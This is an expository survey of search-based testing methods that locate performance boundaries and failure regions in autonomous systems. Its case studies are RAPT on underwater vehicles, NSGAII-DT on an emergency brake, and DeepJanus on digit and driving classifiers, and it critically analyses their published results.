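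Mullins compared the neighbour-based search with a Sobol design, a fixed sequence of points that fills the space evenly. On an artificial function with two inputs and known boundaries, the search needed about 500 tests to cover 90% of the boundary, and the Sobol design needed 1,100. With three inputs, the figures were 12,100 and 26,200. The search therefore needed roughly half as many tests as the Sobol design, but adding the third input increased the number of tests more than twentyfold for both methods.

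The gain was harder to see on a simulated mission with 18 variables, where each method produced at least 850,000 usable runs. The adaptive search placed its samples about 10% closer to the boundaries on average. It also shifted sampling away from the most common type of boundary, giving every other type at least 50% more samples. The true boundaries are unknown, so Mullins could not measure how much of them either method had covered.

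With this many variables, some will barely affect the outcome, and differences in them can make two otherwise similar missions look far apart. RAPT therefore estimates each variable's importance from a decision tree fitted to earlier results and shrinks the scale of the unimportant ones. Mullins tested this by adding up to ten irrelevant variables to the three-input function. The share of samples near the boundary fell by about 15% with the rescaling and about 90% without it.

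Another way to save time is to replace the vehicle's software with a fast imitation. Mullins trained a small neural network on 250 simulated missions to copy the software's speed and heading commands. In a separate set of 5,000 scenarios, 86.8% of the network's boundary regions matched those of the original software. About 95% of the scenarios in which the two behaved differently were near a boundary, so the imitation was least reliable in the regions testers most wanted to examine. The proposed procedure therefore ends by running the original software on the scenarios the imitation selected.

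### Finding the pairs

The second phase, boundary identification, begins after the simulations finish. RAPT groups the missions by how they ended and then looks for similar scenarios in different groups.

It forms the groups by mean-shift clustering, which replaces each score with the average of all the scores within a fixed window around it and repeats this until the scores stop changing. With a window of 50 metres either side, the closest distances for A, B and C all move to 4 metres, and those for D, E and F move to about 408 metres. The engineer has to choose the window but not the number of groups. A window of 500 metres would put all six missions in one group. Clustering is unnecessary if the only scores are pass or fail for the mission and for safety, since there are just four possible combinations.

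RAPT then goes back to the conditions and finds, for each scenario, the nearest one in the other group. For A, B and C this is D, and for D, E and F it is C. Only C and D are each other's nearest, so they form the boundary pair, 0.14 apart. The dissertation's version first splits each group into connected regions, because the same kind of failure can occur in separate parts of the scenario space. It also discards pairs that are too far apart.

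### When the same mission can end differently

So far, each scenario has had one outcome. Real missions are less predictable because currents vary and a submerged vehicle has to estimate its position. An inertial navigation system, for example, does this by adding up the vehicle's own movements, and its estimate gradually drifts from the true position.

To study these effects, Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each one 10 times with random drift and currents. The scenarios varied in the start time and in the latitude and longitude of an obstacle and of a no-go area, which made five dimensions. The vehicle had the no-go area's location but could not detect the area with sonar, so it had to rely on an estimate of its own position. Its software planned routes as though that estimate were exact. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely once, missed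 its survey area once and cut through the no-go area once. Across the scenarios, its closest distance to the no-go area had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The boundary between passing and failing was now a band of scenarios in which either could happen, rather than a sharp line.

The 400,000 runs showed what the noise looked like, but they did not test the search. For that, Mullins and colleagues built artificial functions with the same kind of noise and with boundaries in known places. A sample near a boundary could receive the wrong label, and the dissertation gives the probability as

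P(wrong label at x) = 0.5 × e^(−d(x)² / (2σ))

where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest boundary and σ sets the width of the noisy band. On the boundary the label is a coin toss, and errors become rarer further away. The formula was probably meant to have σ² in place of σ, because Mullins describes σ as a standard deviation.

The comparison with the Sobol design used two measures. Boundary precision is the share of samples that fall close to the true boundary, and coverage is the share of the boundary region that the samples reach. "Close" means within 0.01 of the boundary in the 2019 article and within 0.1 in the dissertation. The adaptive search did better when the band was narrow, but lost its advantage as the band widened. Once σ reached 0.35, it spread its samples as evenly as the Sobol design did.

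The selection rule explains why. With σ at 0.35, a point 0.2 away from the nearest boundary gets the wrong label 47% of the time by the printed formula, or 42% with σ². Neighbours then disagree almost everywhere, so the variance term no longer distinguishes between candidates. Only the distance term still does, and it favours the emptiest parts of the space. Under heavy noise of this kind, the search therefore fails fairly harmlessly, by becoming an ordinary space-filling design.

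Errors that can occur anywhere cause more trouble than errors near a boundary. A single random failure in a safe region raises the variance for every candidate around it, so the search wastes runs there. When Mullins randomly mislabeled samples throughout the space, precision and coverage dropped steeply as the error rate rose from 0 to 10%, although the adaptive search still beat the Sobol design.

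In the vehicle simulation, noise also affected the second phase. As the navigation drift increased, the boundaries widened until RAPT classified the whole scenario space as a boundary. That result is accurate in a sense, since any mission could then pass or fail, but it is of no use to an engineer.

### Looking beneath pass and fail

As a remedy, Mullins and colleagues propose clustering missions by the measurements behind the pass-or-fail scores. They arrange all the scores in a tree, with mission success and safety success at the top. Mission success depends on waypoints, survey tasks and sending data from a transmission area, while safety depends on obstacles, no-go areas and recovery. The bottom level contains 66 detailed scores, including distances.

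Suppose the planned route passes 5 metres outside a no-go area, and the navigation error has a standard deviation of 10 metres. The vehicle will enter the area on about 31% of runs, so its safety score will switch between pass and fail from run to run, but its closest distance to the area will usually change by only 10 or 20 metres. If a slightly stronger current makes the vehicle turn back early, its closest distance to the next waypoint may jump by hundreds of metres, far more than the navigation error. Clustering by distance therefore separates missions that took different routes, while clustering by pass or fail often only splits runs of the same route according to navigation error.

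RAPT uses subclustering because the missions would be too far apart to group well if it used all 66 scores at once. It groups the missions by the two scores at the top of the tree, splits each group by the scores one level down, and continues to the bottom. For example, a mission might succeed only if the vehicle both reaches a waypoint and transmits its data. The top level puts every failure in one group. The next level separates vehicles that missed the waypoint from those that failed to transmit, and RAPT can then find boundary pairs between the two kinds of failure. To recover the boundary for any one score, RAPT merges the small groups that share a value of that score. The procedure took about 20 seconds, compared with about two hours for the original method applied to all 66 scores.

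Mullins and colleagues tested whether boundaries based on distance were more stable. They trained a classifier to tell the two sides of each boundary apart and measured its error as the navigation drift increased. For the pass-or-fail boundaries, the error rose until the classifier did no better than chance. For boundaries based on the distances to the waypoint and the recovery point, the error stayed constant, even when the drift made the vehicle consistently miss its target.

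They chose those two distances because they contribute most to the top-level scores, and other measurements could be less stable. Even a stable boundary may be of little practical interest. If every mission fails, the boundary between two ways of failing can help a programmer understand the software's decisions, but an operator can't use it to judge when the vehicle is safe to use. Someone who knows the mission still has to decide which measurements matter.

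One scenario in the noise study shows what pass-or-fail scores can miss. The vehicle had a 50% chance of returning home safely and a 50% chance of hitting an obstacle on the way back. Small errors in its position estimate changed its assessment of whether it had enough fuel to continue, which is the kind of decision RAPT is meant to find. Mullins found that the variance in mission success was lower there than in some other parts of the scenario space, so a search guided by that score would have favored those other parts. But the variance in the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area peaked at this scenario.

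A search guided by the top-level scores collects few samples near the boundaries lower in the tree, so Mullins recommends searching twice. The first search uses the top-level scores and shows roughly which other boundaries exist. The second uses the measurements that turned out to be interesting.

### Does a boundary pair reveal the cause?

Mullins and colleagues say boundary pairs help engineers diagnose the software's decisions because they link a small change in the scenario to a large change in performance. The pair with the obstacle at 0.80 and 0.79 supports this claim. Only one coordinate changed, so the move changed the outcome in that scene. Like a flip point, the pair is evidence of local sensitivity, but it does not show how often obstacles cause collisions elsewhere.

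Another pair in the same article counts against the claim. RAPT found it from the pass-or-fail scores in the simulation with random effects. The vehicle behaved the same way and made the same decision in both missions, but in one its path touched a no-go area, which broke a safety rule and changed the outcome. An engineer who took the pair as a sign of faulty decision-making would look for the wrong fault. For comparison, the article shows a pair found from the distance measurements, in which the vehicle did make different decisions about when to head for the recovery point.

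Such uninformative pairs seem to be common. While preparing for the sea trial, Mullins found that most pairs on the boundary between safe and unsafe missions differed only slightly in the vehicle's path. Someone has to compare the two paths in a pair before concluding that the software made a different decision.

Even when the decision does change, the reason may be unclear because the two scenarios in a pair usually differ in several conditions. In some pairs, the differences are also larger than "small change" suggests. In the 18-variable study, a distance of 0.01 between scenarios was equivalent to a 27-minute difference in start time or a 457-metre difference in an obstacle's position.

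Mullins works through one pair of missions from that study. In the first, the vehicle failed some of its objectives but stayed safe. In the second, it completed them all but crossed a no-go area on the way home. Some conditions had hardly changed between the missions, and others, such as the positions of the small obstacles, had changed without affecting the route, so Mullins ruled them out as explanations. The remaining difference was the window in which the vehicle was allowed to transmit its data. This window was shorter in the second mission, so the vehicle gave up sooner on passing a barrier and saved enough fuel to finish its tasks. The explanation is plausible but rests on elimination. Rerunning the first mission with only the transmission window changed would test it directly.

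### From the simulator to the sea

A boundary found in a simulator may be in a different place in the real world, or may not exist there. In November 2017 the RAPT team tested five boundary pairs with a real vehicle at the US Navy's test range in Keyport. The vehicle was about 1.5 metres long and had no sonar for detecting obstacles, and the team could not practically put large obstacles in the water. The software therefore steered around virtual no-go areas that it "detected" with a simulated sonar. The trial tested the vehicle's movement and decisions, but not its ability to perceive real objects.

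Beforehand, the team simulated 2,000 slight variations of each selected scenario. Most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the original search had suggested, and some were next to boundaries it had missed. Near one pair, a very small change in the length of the transmission window raised the number of survey areas the vehicle completed from one to three. For the two most sensitive pairs, the team prepared spare versions with the scenarios moved further apart.

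The spares were needed, because the tidal data in the simulator bore almost no relation to the currents at Keyport, and the vehicle's speed also differed from the simulation. Mullins reports these results:

| Boundary | Result at sea |
|---|---|
| Entering a no-go area near a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Abandoning a waypoint | The decision matched, but the rest of the route differed |
| Leaving the survey early to transmit | Appeared after the team changed the transmission windows |
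| Resuming the survey after transmitting | Appeared after the team reduced the starting fuel, but the vehicle turned back earlier than predicted |
| Transmitting before the survey | Matched the simulation, in a single run of the pair |

All five changes in behaviour therefore occurred in the water, though in two cases the original pair was no longer on opposite sides of the boundary. The team picked these five partly because they seemed easiest to reproduce, so the trial cannot show what proportion of the simulator's other boundaries would also appear at sea.

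## Emergency braking: learning which conditions lead to collisions

A boundary pair shows that the outcome changes at one spot in the scenario space. People who build a car's emergency brake usually need a broader description, such as the road shapes and speeds at which it tends to fail. In a 2018 study, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tried to produce such a description automatically. They fit a decision tree to the simulations run so far, then used it to describe the failures and to choose where to search next.

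The brake came from IEE, a company in Luxembourg, and has three parts. A sensor tracks objects ahead of the car and estimates the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit an object if both kept their current speed and path. When that time is short, a camera component determines whether the object is a pedestrian, and a controller then applies the brakes. Each simulation contains one car and one pedestrian and takes 1.2 minutes on average.

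Nine variables define a scenario. Four describe the surroundings: rain or snow, fog, visibility, and the shape of the road, which is straight, one of five ramps or one of eight curves. The other five are the car's initial speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two position coordinates. A test fails if three things are true:

- the pedestrian comes within 50 centimetres of the car's field of view;
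- the system is more than 50% certain that it has detected a pedestrian;
- the car hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

The second condition limits what the study can find. If thick fog hides the pedestrian completely, the car can hit them at full speed and still pass the test. Looking back on the study in 2023, Nejati and colleagues explain that the team counted such cases as failures of object detection rather than of the brake.

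### Ranking scenarios on several scores

The search has one score for each of the three conditions, and it tries to lower the distance while raising the certainty and the impact speed. Adding the scores together would require deciding how many km/h a given amount of certainty is equivalent to, so Ben Abdessalem and colleagues chose NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm that relies on Pareto ranking. In this ranking, one scenario dominates another if it is at least as close to a serious failure on every score and closer on at least one.

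Suppose five simulated collisions all meet the distance condition and differ on the other two scores:

| Scenario | Impact speed | Certainty | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 km/h | 0.55 | First |
| 2 | 50 km/h | 0.80 | First |
| 3 | 35 km/h | 0.95 | First |
| 4 | 45 km/h | 0.70 | Second |
| 5 | 32 km/h | 0.60 | Third |

No other scenario dominates scenarios 1, 2 or 3, because between any two of them, each is better on one score and worse on the other. They form the first front, or Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs. Scenario 2 dominates scenario 4 on both scores. Once the first front is removed, no remaining scenario dominates scenario 4, so it forms the second front, and scenario 5 comes last.

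In each generation, NSGA-II pools the old scenarios with the new ones and keeps the best fronts until the population is full. *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) explains that when only part of a front fits, the algorithm removes the scenarios with the smallest crowding distance, a measure of how far apart a scenario's neighbours on the front are. This keeps the remaining scenarios' scores spread along the trade-off, but two scenarios with very different scores may have nearly the same conditions.

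Pareto ranking works less well with more scores, because a scenario is more likely to beat each rival on at least one of them. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) cites experiments in which nearly the whole population soon belonged to the first front, so the ranking could no longer separate good scenarios from bad ones. It also argues that crowding distance causes problems with three or more scores, though not with two, because it treats each score independently. Its own analysis covers a simple mathematical benchmark, so it doesn't show how much using three scores hurt the braking search.

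### Alternating between search and decision trees

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues call their method NSGAII-DT, where DT stands for decision tree. It starts from 100 varied scenarios and repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. It runs NSGA-II for five generations, at first over the whole scenario space.
2. It labels every scenario simulated so far as a failure or a pass.
3. It fits a decision tree to the labelled scenarios. The tree splits them by one condition at a time, such as "pedestrian speed at least 7.2 km/h", so that each group becomes more uniform.
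4. It picks out the leaves (the final groups) in which more than half the scenarios are failures, and runs NSGA-II again inside each of them.

The tree needs no extra simulations because it reuses results from the genetic search. To avoid fitting chance patterns in the data, the method doesn't split groups that hold less than a tenth of the scenarios. It also skips leaves where at least 95% of the scenarios already fail, since more tests there would add little information.

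Ben Abdessalem and colleagues print an early tree built from 1,200 scenarios. Following one path from the top gives a failure region:

| Conditions so far | Scenarios | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 21% |
| The road curves with a radius of 10 to 40 m | 564 | 41% |
| The pedestrian's direction is also below 218.6° | 412 | 51% |
| The pedestrian's speed is also at least 7.2 km/h | 230 | 69% |

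At each step, the tree splits the remaining scenarios. Failures made up only 2% of the 636 scenarios on other roads, 16% of the remaining scenarios with a larger direction angle, and 28% of those then left with slower pedestrians. The final leaf is the only one where most scenarios are failures, so the next round of search takes place there. It covers half of the 14 road shapes, about three quarters of the directions possible on a curve, and nearly two thirds of the pedestrian speeds. Multiplied together, these fractions come to roughly a quarter of the scenario space.

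A later tree, built from 3,367 scenarios, has three such leaves instead of one. Failures make up 83%, 71% and 63% of their scenarios, and each leaf covers only 2% or 3% of the space. Simulating 3,367 scenarios at 1.2 minutes each would take 67 hours on one machine, so this tree probably doesn't come from one of the 24-hour evaluation runs.

### What the runs found

The evaluation gave NSGAII-DT and plain NSGA-II 15 runs of 24 hours each. Two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in at least one feature of the surroundings, or by a significant margin in at least one movement variable. The totals over all 15 runs were:

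| | NSGA-II | NSGAII-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct scenarios | 708 | 1,045 |
| Failures among them | 411 | 731 |
| Share that failed | 58% | 70% |

NSGAII-DT therefore found 78% more distinct failures, about 49 per run compared with 27. It also completed 30 generations instead of 22 in the same time, because the populations inside the leaves were usually smaller than the original 100.

The study also compared the Pareto fronts on three standard measures. A randomly chosen NSGAII-DT run had a 90% chance of beating a randomly chosen NSGA-II run on hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a front dominates. NSGAII-DT also did significantly better on spread, which reflects how evenly the scenarios lie along the front. Its advantage on generational distance, the average distance to the best front found by any run, was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

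The study shows that the tree improves a genetic search, but it does not compare the search, with or without the tree, to random sampling of scenarios.

### How far to trust the regions

As the runs went on, the average failure region shrank from 17.2% to 3.5% of the scenario space, and the share of failures that fell inside the regions rose from 50% to 89%. In the early tree above, the leaf holds about 159 of some 250 failures, or 63%. A tree that put everything in one failure region would score 100% on that measure, so the researchers also report the share of all scenarios that the tree classified correctly, which rose from 57% to 77%.

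Ben Abdessalem and colleagues computed all these figures on the scenarios they had used to build the trees. They held none back for testing, on the grounds that they used the trees to guide and describe, not to predict. But an engineer who reads "the brake tends to fail on curves when the pedestrian walks fast" will take it as a prediction about scenes nobody has simulated. The limit on small groups makes the trees less likely to merely fit noise, but it doesn't measure how well they would do on new scenarios.

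The search also determined which scenarios were used to build the trees. Failures made up 21% of the scenarios for the early tree and 42% of those for the later one, because the search had spent more of its time where the brake was failing. Failures are also overrepresented within a leaf, where the genetic algorithm creates new scenarios from the worst collisions. The 69% figure is therefore the rate among the tests the algorithm ran, and the rate among random scenes a driver might meet in that region might be much lower.

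Once a leaf's failure rate falls below 50%, it looks safe and the next round of the search includes no tests there, so an early mistake can go uncorrected. Testing 100 new random scenarios inside the regions and 100 outside would give unbiased estimates of both failure rates and take four hours.

Later work has focused more on accuracy. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) compares test-selection methods by the accuracy of the failure rules they produce. On control systems and networks, the best method's rules averaged 83% accuracy. That method used surrogate models to label many tests without running them, and it clearly outperformed one that concentrated its tests near the boundary between passes and failures. The rules were meant to identify spurious failures, which only invalid or unrealistic inputs produce.

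Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also drew the three regions of the best-fitting tree as diagrams and discussed them with three senior engineers at IEE in two two-hour meetings. Only one of the engineers had worked on the research. All the regions made sense to them. They said that a pedestrian on a curve enters the camera's view late, which leaves little time to brake. They suggested a camera with a wider view, a second camera or a warning to drivers to slow down.

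Agreement with intuition is weak evidence, since people can explain most results once they have seen them. The engineers' explanation, that curves are dangerous because pedestrians appear late, also doesn't account for the tightest curves. These should be among the worst, but the two regions printed in the paper cover radii of 15 to 40 metres and exclude the 5- and 10-metre curves. The early tree also groups the 5-metre curve with the straight and ramped roads, where almost nothing failed.

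An episode in which the results did not match expectations is more convincing. In early runs, the descriptions of failure regions surprisingly did not include curved roads. When the researchers investigated, they found an error in the sensor's time-to-collision output, which had caused them to label some real collisions as passes.

Some of the conditions in the regions follow from how the researchers defined failure. Both printed regions require the car to start at more than about 36 km/h. A car that starts at 30 km/h or less and doesn't accelerate can't collide at over 30 km/h, so much of this condition could be known without running a test. The definition may also help explain why no weather condition appears in the printed trees or regions. Fog and heavy rain could still be dangerous because they can prevent detection, but the test doesn't count missed detections.

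Other conditions change from tree to tree. The early tree's region includes only pedestrians moving at 7.2 km/h or faster. Of the two regions shown to the engineers, one includes only pedestrians slower than 6.1 km/h, and the other includes only faster ones walking in a narrow range of directions. These descriptions can all be true, because each also depends on other variables. But an engineer who had seen only the early tree might have concluded that slow pedestrians were fairly safe.

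### A parking system and a different classifier

In 2023 Nejati and colleagues repeated the comparison on an automated valet parking system, which parks a car that the driver has left at the entrance. In the test scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle while the system is parking the car. The simulations varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and how long the pedestrian waits, and each took 19 seconds. Two researchers who had not taken part in the original study ran each method ten times, for at least 300 minutes each time.

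NSGAII-DT found 1,733 distinct failures and NSGA-II found 639, a ratio of 2.7, up from 1.8 in the original study. NSGAII-DT's advantage on the other measures largely disappeared. The two methods ended with equal hypervolume, their spread was almost the same throughout, and NSGA-II finished slightly ahead on generational distance. Nejati and colleagues suspect that the measures explain these results as much as the method does, because NSGAII-DT's population changes size as it moves between leaves, and spread and generational distance can mislead when the compared sets differ in size.

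The count of failures could include the same failure more than once. The replication treated two failures as distinct if they differed in at least one input value. With continuous variables almost any two tests do, so moving a pedestrian slightly could add to the count. Nejati and colleagues point this out. They also report that the 2018 failures included invalid ones, in which the pedestrian walked into the side of the car, and they redefined the distance score to penalise such cases.

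*Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin and Kerscher, 2024) replaces the decision tree with a support vector machine. A decision tree tests one variable at a time, so its regions are boxes. If a collision happens only when the car and the pedestrian reach the same spot at the same time, a faster car needs a pedestrian who sets off earlier, and the failures form a slanting band. Any box that contains this band also contains many scenarios in which one passes safely before the other arrives. The support vector machine used here can draw a curved boundary, which it places as far as it can from the nearest examples on either side.

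Their method, NSGA-II-SVM, fits this classifier after each stretch of genetic search, then simulates 30 new scenarios drawn at random from the predicted failure region. The next stretch starts from the best scenarios so far. In ten runs of about 1,000 simulations on the parking system, it found an average of 93 distinct failures, compared with 69 for NSGAII-DT and 28 for random sampling.

These numbers are much lower than those in the replication partly because Sorokin and Kerscher counted differently. They divided the range of each score into 50 steps and counted at most one failure for each combination of steps. This removes repeated outcomes, but it also counts two collisions under quite different conditions as one if their distances and speeds are similar. The curved region makes diagnosis harder too, because nobody can describe it with a short list of conditions.

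### Many failures in a small area

All these comparisons are based on the number of failures. But an engineer who wants to know which conditions lead to collisions needs failures from everywhere the system fails, and Sorokin and colleagues argue that Pareto optimisation is badly suited to finding them.

Scenario 5 in the table of collisions, an impact at 32 km/h with a certainty of 0.60, is a failure by the study's definition, but NSGA-II ranks it last and drops it in favour of worse collisions. As the search continues, the population moves towards the Pareto front, where no score can get worse for the pedestrian without another getting better. With two scores, the front is at most a curve, whereas the failing combinations of scores fill an area. Sorokin and colleagues argue that the set of scenarios producing the front likewise has at least one dimension fewer than the region of failing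 conditions, so these scenarios leave most of that region uncovered.

The argument requires a failure definition that covers a whole area of scores, as definitions in driving studies usually do. It also describes where a search is heading, but a real search finds many milder failures on the way. If a region is thin, a curve can pass close to every point in it. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much coverage suffers in practice.

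To measure it, Sorokin and colleagues first run the system on an even grid of scenarios and keep the ones that fail. This reference set, Z, approximates the true failure region. If A is the set of failures that a search found, their Coverage Inverted Distance is

CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) × Σ d(z, A)

where |Z| is the number of reference failures, the sum runs over all of them, and d(z, A) is the distance from the reference failure z to the nearest failure in A. Lower values mean better coverage. Suppose that there is one variable and the reference failures are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A search that finds failures at 4.8, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 has distances of 3.8, 2.8, 1.8, 0.8 and 0, which average 1.84. A search that finds only two failures, at 1.5 and 4.5, averages 0.7 and so covers the region better.

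They tested the parking system with a grid of 25 values for each of its three variables, or 15,625 scenarios, under three increasingly strict definitions of failure. Four methods each had ten runs of 2,000 simulations. Besides random sampling and NSGA-II, they included a version of NSGA-II that also rewards tests for being unlike earlier ones, and OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidate scenarios towards the best ones found. The average CID values were:

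| Failure definition | Share of grid failing | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random sampling had the best average in every row. In one run with the broad definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random sampling found 89, but NSGA-II's failures were clustered while the random ones were spread across the whole region. NSGA-II's count includes failures from every generation, so even including the milder failures it found along the way did not make up for the clustering.

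Sorokin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a classifier of handwritten digits, again with three failure definitions. Across the two systems, random sampling covered the failures significantly better than NSGA-II or OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was NSGA-II on the parking system with the strict definition. The digit results are less informative because 18% to 27% of the grid failed, and guided search helps little when failures are so common.

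NSGA-II found a first failure in the parking system in fewer iterations than random sampling. It needed an average of 1.5, 4.5 and 3.4 iterations under the three definitions, compared with 5, 7 and 10 for random sampling. The better method therefore depends on whether the tester wants to know if the system can fail or which conditions make it fail.

Random sampling would probably lose its lead in a system that fails very rarely. Under the broad definition, 2,000 random tests should find about 70 failures, which is enough to outline a region in three dimensions. Under the strict definition they should find only eight, and there the diversity version of NSGA-II did almost as well as random sampling. If one scenario in 100,000 failed, 2,000 random tests would usually find no failures. The metric can't show what happens in larger spaces, because the same grid for nine continuous variables would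 need almost four trillion simulations.

Sorokin and colleagues did not test NSGAII-DT. It searches several leaves separately, which could spread the failures out more, but it uses the same Pareto ranking inside each leaf. If the failures cluster there, the next tree will draw a tight box around the cluster. The regions in the braking study could then have shrunk because the method was locating the dangerous conditions more precisely, or because it had stopped searching the rest of them. An independent sample of the space would be needed to tell which.

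### When the trade-offs are the goal

Testers sometimes need the best trade-offs between two goals rather than coverage. If they distort photographs until a classifier fails, they learn little from images that people couldn't recognise either. The useful distortions are the best trade-offs between harming the classifier's performance and resembling the original, and they form a Pareto front. *TESTNAV* uses NSGA-II to find that front.

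Its experiments combine four kinds of distortion, each at six levels including "none". For images, these are noise, blur, brightness and loss of resolution. This gives 6⁴, or 1,296, combinations, few enough to run them all and find the true front. The front contained between 12 and 30 combinations, depending on the task and the measure of resemblance. Each method's score is the share of the front it had found, averaged over the course of the search, so searching in random order scores about 0.5.

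Both objectives mattered. A version that optimized only for harming performance scored between 0.185 and 0.384, well below random order, because it concentrated on badly degraded inputs. When the only objective was preserving resemblance, the score came within 0.085 of the full method's.

Pareto search performed best in three of eight pairings of task and resemblance measure. In the other five, either greedy search or a genetic algorithm that merged the two objectives into one score did better. According to the paper, Pareto search helps when the front is broad. It won on both image fronts, which had 27 combinations each, and on a code-writing front with 24, but it lost on the largest front, which had 30. If breadth matters, it must mean more than the number of combinations. The researchers also chose the search settings by trying 64 options on these same tasks and keeping the one that recovered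 the fronts most fully, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

The savings were also moderate, since *TESTNAV* had to run between 36% and 89% of all the combinations to find the whole front. Still, the results fit the argument about coverage. NSGA-II is a reasonable tool for finding the front, but a poor one if the tester also needs to know about everything behind it.

### Changing one condition at a time

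Nejati and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 study never used the tree's conditions to find the root causes of failures. The conditions show only which features are associated with failure. In the early tree, 69% of the scenarios with fast pedestrians failed, compared with 28% of those with slower ones. But the scenarios with fast pedestrians may also have had faster cars or worse starting positions for the pedestrians, especially since the search generated new scenarios from the ones that had gone badly.

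An engineer could use the simulator to check whether the pedestrian's speed causes these failures. Rerunning the 230 scenarios in the leaf with that speed lowered to 5 km/h and the other eight variables unchanged would take under five hours. If the failure rate dropped from 69% to around 28%, the pedestrian's speed would account for the difference in these scenes. If it stayed near 69%, the tree's split would reflect something correlated with speed, not the effect of speed itself.

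A drop would be ambiguous, because a slower pedestrian also reaches the car's path later. The brake might work better with slow pedestrians, or the car might have passed before they arrived. A second set of runs could start the pedestrian closer to the car's path, so that they arrive at the original time but at the lower speed.

The same approach would test the engineers' explanation for curves. All eight curves allow the same pedestrian positions and directions, so one can vary the radius from 5 to 40 metres and record the outcome and when the pedestrian enters the camera's view. If late detection is the reason, the failures should depend on when the pedestrian comes into view.

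Comparing a curve with a straight road is harder, even though road shape is the first condition in the early tree. The study allows different pedestrian positions on each type of road, and the two types share no values for one of the two position coordinates. Engineers therefore cannot test the effect of road shape alone unless they first widen the permitted positions.

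## Digits, roads and photographs: paired inputs on each side of a boundary

The braking study described each scenario with nine variables, but a photograph has no such short description. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and almost every combination of them is noise. A search that changes pixels freely will quickly find images that change a classifier's answer. Many of these images will have no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the change was a mistake.

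Test designers avoid this problem by searching a smaller space in which most points correspond to plausible inputs. They can build that space by hand, from the curves of a pen stroke or a road, or train a neural network to learn it from examples.

### Digits as curves, roads as splines

*Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduces DeepJanus, a tool that searches a hand-built space for boundary pairs, in which the system handles one input correctly and gets the other wrong. Riccio and Tonella call a set of such pairs, spread out along the boundary, the frontier of behaviours. They tried the tool on a classifier of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and on a network that steers a simulated car from its camera images.

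DeepJanus alters a digit by tracing it with Bézier curves, the smooth curves used in drawing software. Each curve has a start point, an end point and two control points that bend it. A mutation moves one of these points slightly, and the tool redraws the digit as a 28 by 28 pixel image. Because the strokes stay smooth, the mutation looks like a change of handwriting rather than noise in the image.

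Roads are represented the same way. A spline (a smooth curve built from short pieces) joins a row of control points to form the centre line, and a mutation moves one point. DeepJanus rejects roads that cross themselves or leave a fixed square. Only the road's shape changes, while the two lanes, green grass and clear weather stay constant, so the search can find dangerous road shapes but not dangerous weather.

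### Evolving pairs

Each member of the population is a pair of inputs. DeepJanus starts from a seed, which is an input that the system handles correctly. It copies the seed twice and mutates one copy. Each later mutation changes one input in the pair. DeepJanus selects pairs using NSGA-II, the same genetic algorithm as in the braking study, with two fitness functions.

The first brings the pair to the boundary. Let e(m) be the margin by which the system gets input m right, with a negative value if it gets m wrong. For digits, this is the network's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other. For driving, it is half the lane width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. The search minimises

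f₂ = e(m₁) × e(m₂) if this is positive, and −1 otherwise

Two digits with margins of 0.9 and 0.8 score 0.72, the product of the margins. If mutation lowers the second margin to 0.1, the score falls to 0.09. Once that margin drops below zero, the pair straddles the boundary and gets −1, the best possible score. If both digits are misclassified, the product is positive again, so the search gains nothing by going far past the boundary.

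The second fitness function rewards novelty, and closeness within the pair. The search maximises

f₁ = s − k × d(m₁, m₂)

where d is the distance between the two members and s is the distance from this pair to the most similar pair found so far. Riccio and Tonella set k to 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads, so novelty counts for much more than closeness. In preliminary runs without the novelty term, the search tended to get stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier, much like the clustering that Sorokin and colleagues later measured in the parking system.

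DeepJanus keeps the pairs that straddle the boundary in an archive. It adds a new pair if that pair is further than a set threshold from every pair already there. Otherwise, it compares the new pair with its nearest neighbour and keeps the one whose members are closer together. A lower threshold gives a more detailed map with more pairs. DeepJanus also uses new pairs from unused seeds to replace pairs whose seed already has a descendant in the archive, so that a few easy seeds don't dominate the search.

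### The radius of the frontier

A good system should tolerate larger departures from a simple input before it fails. To measure this, Riccio and Tonella choose a reference input Ω that any system ought to handle, and average the distance to it:

radius(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ dist(m, Ω)

S contains either the correct members of the pairs (the inner frontier) or the incorrect ones (the outer frontier). For digits, Ω is the same digit in a computer font that resembles handwriting, and the distance is the straight-line distance between pixel values. For roads, Ω is a straight road, and the distance is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of points and angles into another.

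They trained a good and a poor version of each system. The digit classifiers had the same design and data but different learning rates, and reached 99.11% and 84.34% accuracy. The poor driving network learned from a single wavy road, and the good one from a larger set that included 30 varied roads. DeepJanus ran ten times on each version, with these average radii:

| Frontier | Well trained | Poorly trained | p-value |
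|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, inner | 10.58 | 10.28 | 0.0003 |
| Digits, outer | 10.60 | 10.33 | 0.0006 |
| Roads, inner | 55.97 | 52.85 | 0.018 |
| Roads, outer | 57.24 | 55.57 | 0.093 |

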